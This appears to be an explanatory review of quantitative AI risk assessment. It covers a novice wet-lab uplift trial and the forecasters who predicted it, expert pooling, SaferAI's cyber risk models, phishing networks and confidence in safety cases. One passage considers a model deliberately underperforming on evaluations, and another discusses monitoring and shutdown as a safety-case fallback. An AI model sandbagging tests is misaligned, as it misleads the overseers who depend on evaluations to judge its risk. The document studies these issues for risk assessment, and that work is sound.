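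The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions. They used harmless materials and had to pick the right ones from a list that included irrelevant items. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together model the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as unsuccessful.

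| Task | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |

Only four people with language models and five without them completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can greatly change such a result. Two more successes in the group with language models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

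*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that language models helped novices substantially on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next, and that laboratory skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in their trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

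### Why the Bayesian estimate points the other way

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that language models helped. For a typical task of this kind, including ones outside the trial, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

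The headline ratio of 0.79 uses only the nine people who completed everything. An assessor who gave each group's completion rate a uniform prior and looked only at those nine would put the probability that the models helped at 36%. The hierarchical model also uses the results of people who completed only some of the tasks. For example, 53 people with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 without them.

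Multiplying the three core ratios in the table gives about 1.6, because the better results in cell culture and virus production outweigh the worse one in cloning. The more careful Bayesian model assigns each participant a skill level, since people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another. If success at the three tasks were independent, only one or two people in each group would be expected to complete all three, but four did in one group and five in the other. The model also uses partial pooling across the five tasks, so good results on other tasks raise the estimate for cloning.

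The rise from 36% to 78% therefore comes partly from extra data and partly from assumptions. Because there were only five tasks, the results depend on the prior for how much AI's effect varies between tasks, especially the prediction for an unseen task. Hong and colleagues used weakly informative priors, and after the trial they chose among four models by testing how well each predicted held-out results. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The headline ratio and the Bayesian estimate are both consistent with a moderately harmful or moderately helpful effect.

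In a separate analysis of how far participants got, those with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. The probability that the models helped people progress was between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks analysed. These results are better evidence that AI gives some help than that it enables a novice to finish a task.

### What the forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people forecast the trial's outcome before they knew the results. Thirty were "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would complete all three core tasks with language models and 12% without them.

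The trial is strong evidence against the first figure, a 27% success rate with language models. If that rate were correct, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The evidence against the second figure, 12%, is weaker, because that rate would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

The trial provides less evidence about how much AI helps. The two forecasts imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within both the confidence interval and the Bayesian credible interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant benefit 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. That result alone favours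 "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only about 1.5 to 1. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is about 3.5 to 1.

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%. Virologists were furthest away, at 40% and 30%, although a group of 17 is too small to show that knowledge of virology makes such forecasts worse. Forecasters often overestimate the effect of an intervention. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found this across 66 projects, although the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect.

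*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found the opposite mistake on benchmarks: respondents, and superforecasters in particular, had underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Superforecasters did best on the Active Site trial, but this underestimate is a reason for caution about trusting them on the next generation of models. After seeing the trial results, the panel gave a median forecast for the group with language models of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it repeated it in 2030.

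### How much the trial changed their view of the risk

The 77 respondents had also forecast the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, an odds multiplier of 0.67.

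The respondents also considered a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without them, a fivefold uplift, and 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with language models. The table converts these and the earlier medians into odds multipliers.

| Evidence | Median before | Median after | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: AI matches the best virology team | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
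| Imagined: AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Imagined: developers and governments add safeguards to the influenza scenario | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.32 |
| Real: result of the 2025 trial | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Imagined: fivefold uplift in a 2026 trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |

These shifts are small next to the initial disagreement. In the first survey of the 77, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Suppose new evidence multiplied the odds of a forecaster at 0.005% by 5 and the odds of a forecaster at 1% by 0.67. Their forecasts would move to 0.025% and 0.67%, and the higher would still be more than 25 times the lower. To get from 1% to 0.005%, the second forecaster would need about 13 reassuring results, each as strong as the trial.

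A small multiplier can still be reasonable. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks, and trained scientists could cause either. If a forecaster attributed a third of her 0.3% to novices using AI, and the trial convinced her that this part was negligible, she would lower her forecast to 0.2%. The trial could surprise her much more than that shift suggests.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but warns that trials may understate what models can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Other people may later build tools that make the same model more useful. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so a forecaster who applies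 the result to a later model must judge how much has changed.

### What the medians hide

The multiplier of 0.67 describes the change in the median forecast, which may differ from how much a typical respondent's forecast changed. The median of the 65 respondents' individual multipliers was exactly 1, since the middle respondent was among the 30 who did not change their forecasts.

The size of the shift is uncertain too. If Parry and colleagues rounded the medians to one decimal place, the true multiplier could be between 0.43 and almost 1. Their main text gives the first-survey median for all 77 respondents as 0.3%, but a footnote gives it as 0.2% and says 0.3% is the median for the 65 who answered twice. If the footnote is right, choosing which respondents to count affects the median as much as the trial result does.

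Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts before answering again, as experts do in the IDEA protocol. Their second risk forecasts were notably closer together than their first. If everyone interpreted the trial result in the same way, Bayes' rule would explain little of this agreement. After multiplying everyone's odds by 0.67, someone who started at 1% would still give a risk about 200 times as high as someone who started at 0.005%. That ratio narrows only if people draw different conclusions from the trial or move towards their colleagues' forecasts.

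It can be sensible for experts to move their forecasts towards those of a well-informed colleague, but this means the survey measured the combined effect of the trial and other people's opinions. Parry and colleagues report no comparison group that saw only one of the two, or neither. Other news during the three months may also have changed some answers.

### Pooling experts before or after updating

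A decision maker often wants one probability from a whole panel. The simplest method is *linear pooling*, which takes an average of the experts' probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling*, also called geometric pooling, averages on a multiplicative scale. For a question with two possible answers and two equally weighted experts, the two methods are:

linear: pooled probability = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

logarithmic: pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

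In the earlier example, one expert was 80% confident that a model was sound and her colleague was 20% confident. Both then saw 300 clean runs, which were about 20 times as probable for a sound model as for a flawed one. The decision maker can pool their priors and update the pooled prior, or let each expert update and then pool the posteriors.

| | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
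| Pooled prior | 50% | 50% |
| Pool first, then update | 95% | 95% |
| Update first, then pool | 91% | 95% |

With linear pooling, the same experts, beliefs and test leave 5% doubt if the decision maker averages the priors before updating, and 9% if each expert updates first and the decision maker averages the posteriors. The results differ because updating the pooled prior also changes the experts' weights. The first expert had given the clean record a probability of 79%, and her colleague had given it only 23%, so her weight rises from 50% to 77%. If the decision maker averages the posteriors instead, each expert keeps a weight of 50%.

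Logarithmic pooling avoids this because both experts multiply their odds by the same 20, so the geometric average of their odds is also multiplied by √(20 × 20) = 20. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) uses the term *externally Bayesian* for methods that give the same answer in either order. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pooling is the only such method.

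Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* why a group should reach the same conclusion whether it receives information before or after combining its forecasts. Otherwise, someone who controls the timing can influence the conclusion. A developer could, for example, release test results before or after a panel combined its forecasts, depending on which gave the more favourable number.

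The drawback of this consistency is that logarithmic pooling with fixed weights never gives more influence to the expert who predicted the results better, though many people would want it to. It is also very sensitive to low probabilities. For the two forecasters at 0.005% and 1%, linear pooling gives 0.50% and logarithmic pooling gives 0.07%. That sevenfold difference is larger than the effect of any evaluation result in the table of odds multipliers. If the lower forecast were 100 times lower, the linear pool would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.007%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero.

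Dietrich and List add that the right method depends on whether the experts have the same information. Suppose two experts both start at 0.3% and both end at 1.5%. If they read the same evaluation, the group should also be at 1.5%. But if each read a different, independent evaluation, each evaluation multiplies the odds by about 5, so the group should be at about 7%. Neither form of averaging can produce 7%, because the average of two identical forecasts is the same forecast. For private information, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which combines the experts' evidence. *Support for geometric pooling* argues that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling can also match what a full Bayesian would learn from other people's stated beliefs.

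Real panels also disagree about what a result means. In the earlier exercise with hacking puzzles, one group of experts saw strong evidence of danger where another saw little. Suppose that, of the two forecasters at 0.005% and 1%, one thinks an evaluation result should multiply the odds of an outbreak by 5 and the other thinks it is irrelevant. With linear pooling, the combined risk rises from 0.50% to 0.51% if the forecaster at 0.005% updates, but to 2.4% if the forecaster at 1% does.

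With logarithmic pooling, the odds rise by a factor of √(5 × 1), or about 2.2, in both cases, and the pooled risk goes from 0.07% to 0.16%. The group's posterior odds always equal its pooled prior odds multiplied by its pooled likelihood ratio. If a panel publishes both numbers, readers who reject its prior can still apply its likelihood ratio to their own.

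## Risk models and safety cases for frontier AI

Few published estimates of the risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) include a likelihood ratio that readers could apply to their own priors. Most start with experts estimating how large the risk would be if a model had a particular capability.

### Two ways to use an evaluation result

In *likelihood updating*, an assessor applies Bayes' rule to a stated prior and likelihood. In *conditional elicitation*, an expert considers a real or imagined result and states the probability of harm directly. Her answer is also a posterior, so a perfectly consistent expert would reach the same number with either method.

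Conditional elicitation is much more common. Researchers used it for the forecasts about virology tests and influenza, and for the hacking puzzles that divided two groups of cybersecurity experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites other examples, including an estimate of how much the risk of an epidemic would grow if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Conditional elicitation requires fewer numbers than likelihood updating, and experts can use it for capabilities that no model has yet.

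If an expert reports only a final probability, nobody else can correct it after learning more about the test. Suppose a model solves a hard hacking puzzle, and an expert puts the chance that it could help criminals write malware at 69%. She started from a prior of 20% and assumed that a capable model would solve the puzzle 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. A colleague then discovers that the solution was online before the model's training, so an incapable model would have solved the puzzle 60% of the time. The corrected probability is 27%, but the colleague can calculate it only if the expert has reported her prior and her assumed solve rate for capable models.

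Conditional elicitation also makes it hard to combine tests. If each benchmark has five possible results, an expert has to answer five questions for one benchmark, 25 for two and 125 for three. An assessor who has likelihoods can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate tests, provided the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous.

### From a benchmark task to annual damage

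The method that Murray and colleagues propose relies on conditional elicitation. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and they developed the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps: choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick benchmarks, ask experts how AI would change each factor, and combine the answers. For each scenario, the expected damage in a year is

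number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of its steps succeeding. The team takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

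Estimates for the world without AI come from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one of them twelve probabilities and secretly falsified three, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was reading carefully, but he would have missed an error that experts generally share.

The experts then consider a hypothetical AI model, described by the hardest benchmark task it can solve more than nine times in ten. The team picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest coding task its AI could solve. The team asks the experts to assume that the model also solves all easier tasks and usually fails harder ones, and to infer its broader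 abilities. Each answer therefore includes the expert's private judgement about what the benchmark measures.

For each factor and task, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. The team fits a beta distribution to estimates of probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a *PERT distribution*, a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If the most likely value is m, the mean is

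(a + 4m + b) / 6

A PERT distribution with a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 120 has a mean of 35. It rules out anything above the maximum, which is risky when estimating damage because a rare disaster can account for much of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

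Finally, a computer draws random values from these distributions and calculates the damage for each draw. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, which preserves disagreements between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it triples each of the four factors. Their total multipliers are 1 and 81, with a mean of 41. Averaging their answers for each factor first would double each factor and give a total multiplier of only 16.

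The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian belief network that starts from the benchmark results. The calculation runs mainly in one direction, from the benchmark to the damage, so the cyber models cannot, for example, calculate the chance that one attack step succeeded given that another did. An analyst with new data on real attacks would therefore have to revise the estimates by hand or extend the network.

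### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies paid people to find.

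Estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. The increase from the October 2025 AI was largest for phishing. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The team also compared ransomware attacks on small and large companies and found no clear sign that AI would let criminals pursue bigger targets.

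In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and partly an artefact of how the estimates expressed uncertainty. For example, the PERT distribution with a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 120 has a mean of 35. If an estimator tries to report a small increase by raising the most likely value to 22, but gives a narrower range of 15 to 35, the mean falls to 23.

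Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has also advanced since October 2025, so an assessor of a current model would need its scores on the same benchmarks and a mapping from those scores to the hardest task it can solve. That mapping is approximate because models do not pass tasks in strict order of difficulty. If the model solved every task, the method could not distinguish it from a more capable one.

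### Human and simulated experts

Eliciting estimates from experts is slow. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies, with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. This meant 50 sets of estimates per expert in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every task. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder.

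For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five characters with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The team compared the two kinds of panel on the ransomware scenario:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of attack steps | | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, never more than 15% away |
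| Quantities such as attackers and damage | | Up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total damage from AI | Sometimes more than ten times the simulated estimate | |
| Effect of harder tasks | Risk always rises | Risk sometimes falls |
| Disagreement within the panel | Larger | Smaller |

The close match on probabilities is therefore weak evidence about the total. If the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The comparison also can't establish which panel is right, because nobody knows the true effect of AI on this kind of crime.

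Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts might disagree less because they are too alike. This seems likely, since even models from different companies tend to make the same errors when asked for priors. Five experts simulated by one model should not count as five independent opinions. Simulated experts do make it easy to repeat an exercise with different wording or assumptions, which helps show how much the answers depend on either.

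### Which way the simplifications push

The method assumes that alternative routes to the same goal succeed or fail independently. If an attacker has two ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51% if they are independent. If both depend on the same weakness, the chance is only 30%, so the assumption overstates the risk in this case.

The method also leaves out routes the team did not think of. Engineers usually add a "leak" probability to such models to cover them, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. An unmodelled third route with an independent 10% chance would raise the 51% to 56%.

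Other simplifications raise or lower the risk estimate. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if every safeguard had failed, and they leave out improvements that defenders might make in response. Both choices tend to raise the estimate. The models also assume that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, which tends to lower the estimate because a more reliable crime should attract more criminals. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody has measured any of them well enough to know.

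Perhaps the most important simplification is treating evaluation results as accurate. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect accounting for these errors to affect the estimated risk more than any other factor, because it would change every step of every attack at once.

In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each step has a 20% chance of success with a weak model and a 50% chance with a strong one. Before testing, an assessor thinks the model is equally likely to be weak or strong. The model then fails a hard task that a weak model would always fail and a strong one would fail 30% of the time, because of poor testing or deliberate underperformance. The probability that the model is strong falls from 50% to 23%. The whole attack has a 0.03% chance of success with a weak model and 3.1% with a strong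 one. Weighted by the updated probabilities, the average is 0.75%, which is 23 times the figure for an assessor who assumes the model is weak.

The example combines conditional elicitation, which gives the risk at each true level of ability, with a likelihood that connects the test result to that ability. SaferAI's networks can already accept a probability distribution over the benchmark tasks instead of a single task. An assessor would still need a prior for the model's ability and an estimate of how often tests miss that ability. Red teams could help with the estimate by trying to elicit stronger performance from the same model.

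### A network for AI-aided phishing

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed networks that use more kinds of evidence. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues sketch one for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or money. Its final quantity is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They offer it as an illustration of the method and list the evidence that could inform each part:

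| Part of the network | Tests of AI models | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic messages | Benchmarks, attempts to bypass refusals and filters | |
| Choosing and researching targets | Benchmarks | Reports on attackers' current methods |
| Automating attacks | Tests of planning, tool use and independent action | Price and availability of criminal AI services |
| Volume of attacks | | Past attack counts, studies of how much AI helps attackers at each skill level |
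| Defences | Detection accuracy, strength of filters, refusal rates | Staff training studies, cost of protection |

Jackson and colleagues propose giving each expert's belief a weight, equivalent to a number of observations, and then updating it on data. This method, called likelihood updating, works well when the data are counts. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI wrote and targeted automatically, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose an expert expected 30% and a trial with 100 recipients found 54%. Her estimate would rise to 50% if her belief had the weight of 20 recipients, but only to 34% if it had the weight of 500.

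A benchmark score can't update the click rate in this way, because someone first has to specify how scores relate to clicks. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Historical data can have the same problem. Observed phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but an assessor who wants to use this as evidence about AI has to estimate how much attacks would have increased without AI.

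Including defences could change the conclusion. The researchers who measured the 54% click rate also found that a 2024 Claude model detected 97% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. If such a filter worked equally well in practice, 1.5% of the AI-written emails would both reach a recipient and get a click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing with no filter. But attackers would adapt their messages to avoid the filter, so the detection rate measured on a fixed set of emails may not last.

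### Developers' thresholds

Jackson and colleagues also compared the cyber thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks as of 2025. These frameworks specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Most thresholds contained no probabilities and relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few used numbers other than probabilities. Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta's mentioned vulnerabilities that would take human experts a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity as a threshold, but a later version dropped it.

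A developer can use a capability threshold to make decisions without stating a prior. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Otherwise, it may release the model without them. The threshold still reflects a judgement about how capability relates to harm, but outsiders can't tell what that judgement was. For others to criticise it, the developer would need to publish the probability it assigned to unacceptable harm before testing, and how likely the test results would be if the risk were acceptable and if it were not.

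### Confidence in a safety case

Touzet and colleagues distinguish a risk model, which traces the paths from a hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe each one is, from a safety case, which is an argument for a particular claim and is not meant to cover every path. They recommend using the risk model's results as evidence in the safety case.

Someone who relies on a safety case also needs to know how likely the argument is to be sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined this for an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Testers cannot check for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so part of the argument relies on a fallback claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days of the attack.

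Three claims support this. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day. Each claim needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is good enough. Adding the assumption that the three claims suffice makes seven components.

If all seven must hold and are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven. For 95% overall, with equal confidence p in each,

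p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

The developer therefore needs about 99.3% confidence in every component of one small part of the case. If a full case had 70 such components, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify confidence that high, especially in claims about future events.

Independence is doubtful here, since the same budget and staff may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. But the result does not depend on it. The chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate doubts, however they are related. Barrett and colleagues describe this bound as assuming independence, but it holds without it. The table shows how far the relationship between the doubts can change the confidence in all seven:

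| Confidence in each component | Doubts never coincide | Independent | Doubts always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |

With strong components, confidence is still about 95% even under the worst relationship between them. With weaker components, it can range from 30% to 90%, so an assessor who multiplies the seven figures may be far too pessimistic. Multiplying can also make an assessor too optimistic. Littlewood and Wright showed with their network that when two alternative arguments for the same claim share a weakness, multiplying the doubts about each makes the claim look too certain.

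Multiplication can also lower the calculated confidence when an author splits one assumption into three and admits some doubt about each, even though readers now understand the argument better. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the approach Barrett and colleagues used, let assessors adjust the numbers by hand. They also advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

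Test results again enter this calculation through conditional elicitation, with an assessor directly assigning each claim a probability given its evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest using simulated experts for this too. Simulated experts make the numbers easier to reproduce, but a reader still cannot tell how much of a claimed 99.3% probability came from the evidence.

Even 95% confidence may be too low if the possible harm is catastrophic, because under the worst prior it still leaves roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe.

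### Whether probability suits the problem

Some risk analysts object to expressing risk as a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that such a number hides how little evidence may lie behind it. In his example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four of the six faces have stars. Lohn calls 1/6 the *Belief* in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

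A single probability requires an assumption about the hidden faces. If stars are as common on them as on the visible faces, the probability of a star is 1/3. If each hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank, it is 5/12. Belief and Plausibility need neither assumption. In this simple case they are the lowest and highest probabilities in a credal set, but Lohn warns that this may not hold when analysts combine conflicting evidence.

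Lohn proposes that experts assessing AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He then calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. An expert with 25% certainty for and 75% against gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, but a policymaker should treat their answers very differently. Lohn adds that two groups with equally strong evidence for catastrophe could give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, because one has much more evidence against it.

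The alternative has a problem similar to choosing a prior, because its results depend on how the experts' remaining confidence is treated and which rule combines their evidence. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, combining their evidence gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

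His criticism applies least to ordinary cybercrime. He grants that probability often suits cyber intrusions, because they are common enough for statistics and have causes that analysts can trace step by step. This supports SaferAI's estimates of the risk without AI. Its estimates of the risk that AI adds are more open to his criticism because, according to Murray and colleagues, no objective data connect benchmark scores to changes in the risk factors.

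They argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. Their study supports the first claim, since it traced most of the disagreement to quantities such as the number of attackers. A debate about whether AI poses a "significant" risk would not have done that. Also asking for Lohn's three-part answers could show whether experts disagree because they weigh the evidence differently or because some admit to knowing less, but neither kind of number shows which expert is right.

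Predictions about real events could help test these risk models. Murray and colleagues hope to register forecasts before controlled trials of how much AI helps attackers. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt a victim's files and threaten to publish them. They think security companies should be able to detect an increase that large, although it would be hard to prove that AI had caused it.

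To learn from the outcome, an assessor would also need likelihoods, which conditional elicitation leaves out. Suppose AI reaches that level and no increase appears within a year. She might think the lack of an increase had a 20% chance if the risk model is right, because criminals can be slow to adopt new tools, and a 90% chance if it is wrong. If she was 50% confident in the risk model beforehand, her confidence should fall to 18%.
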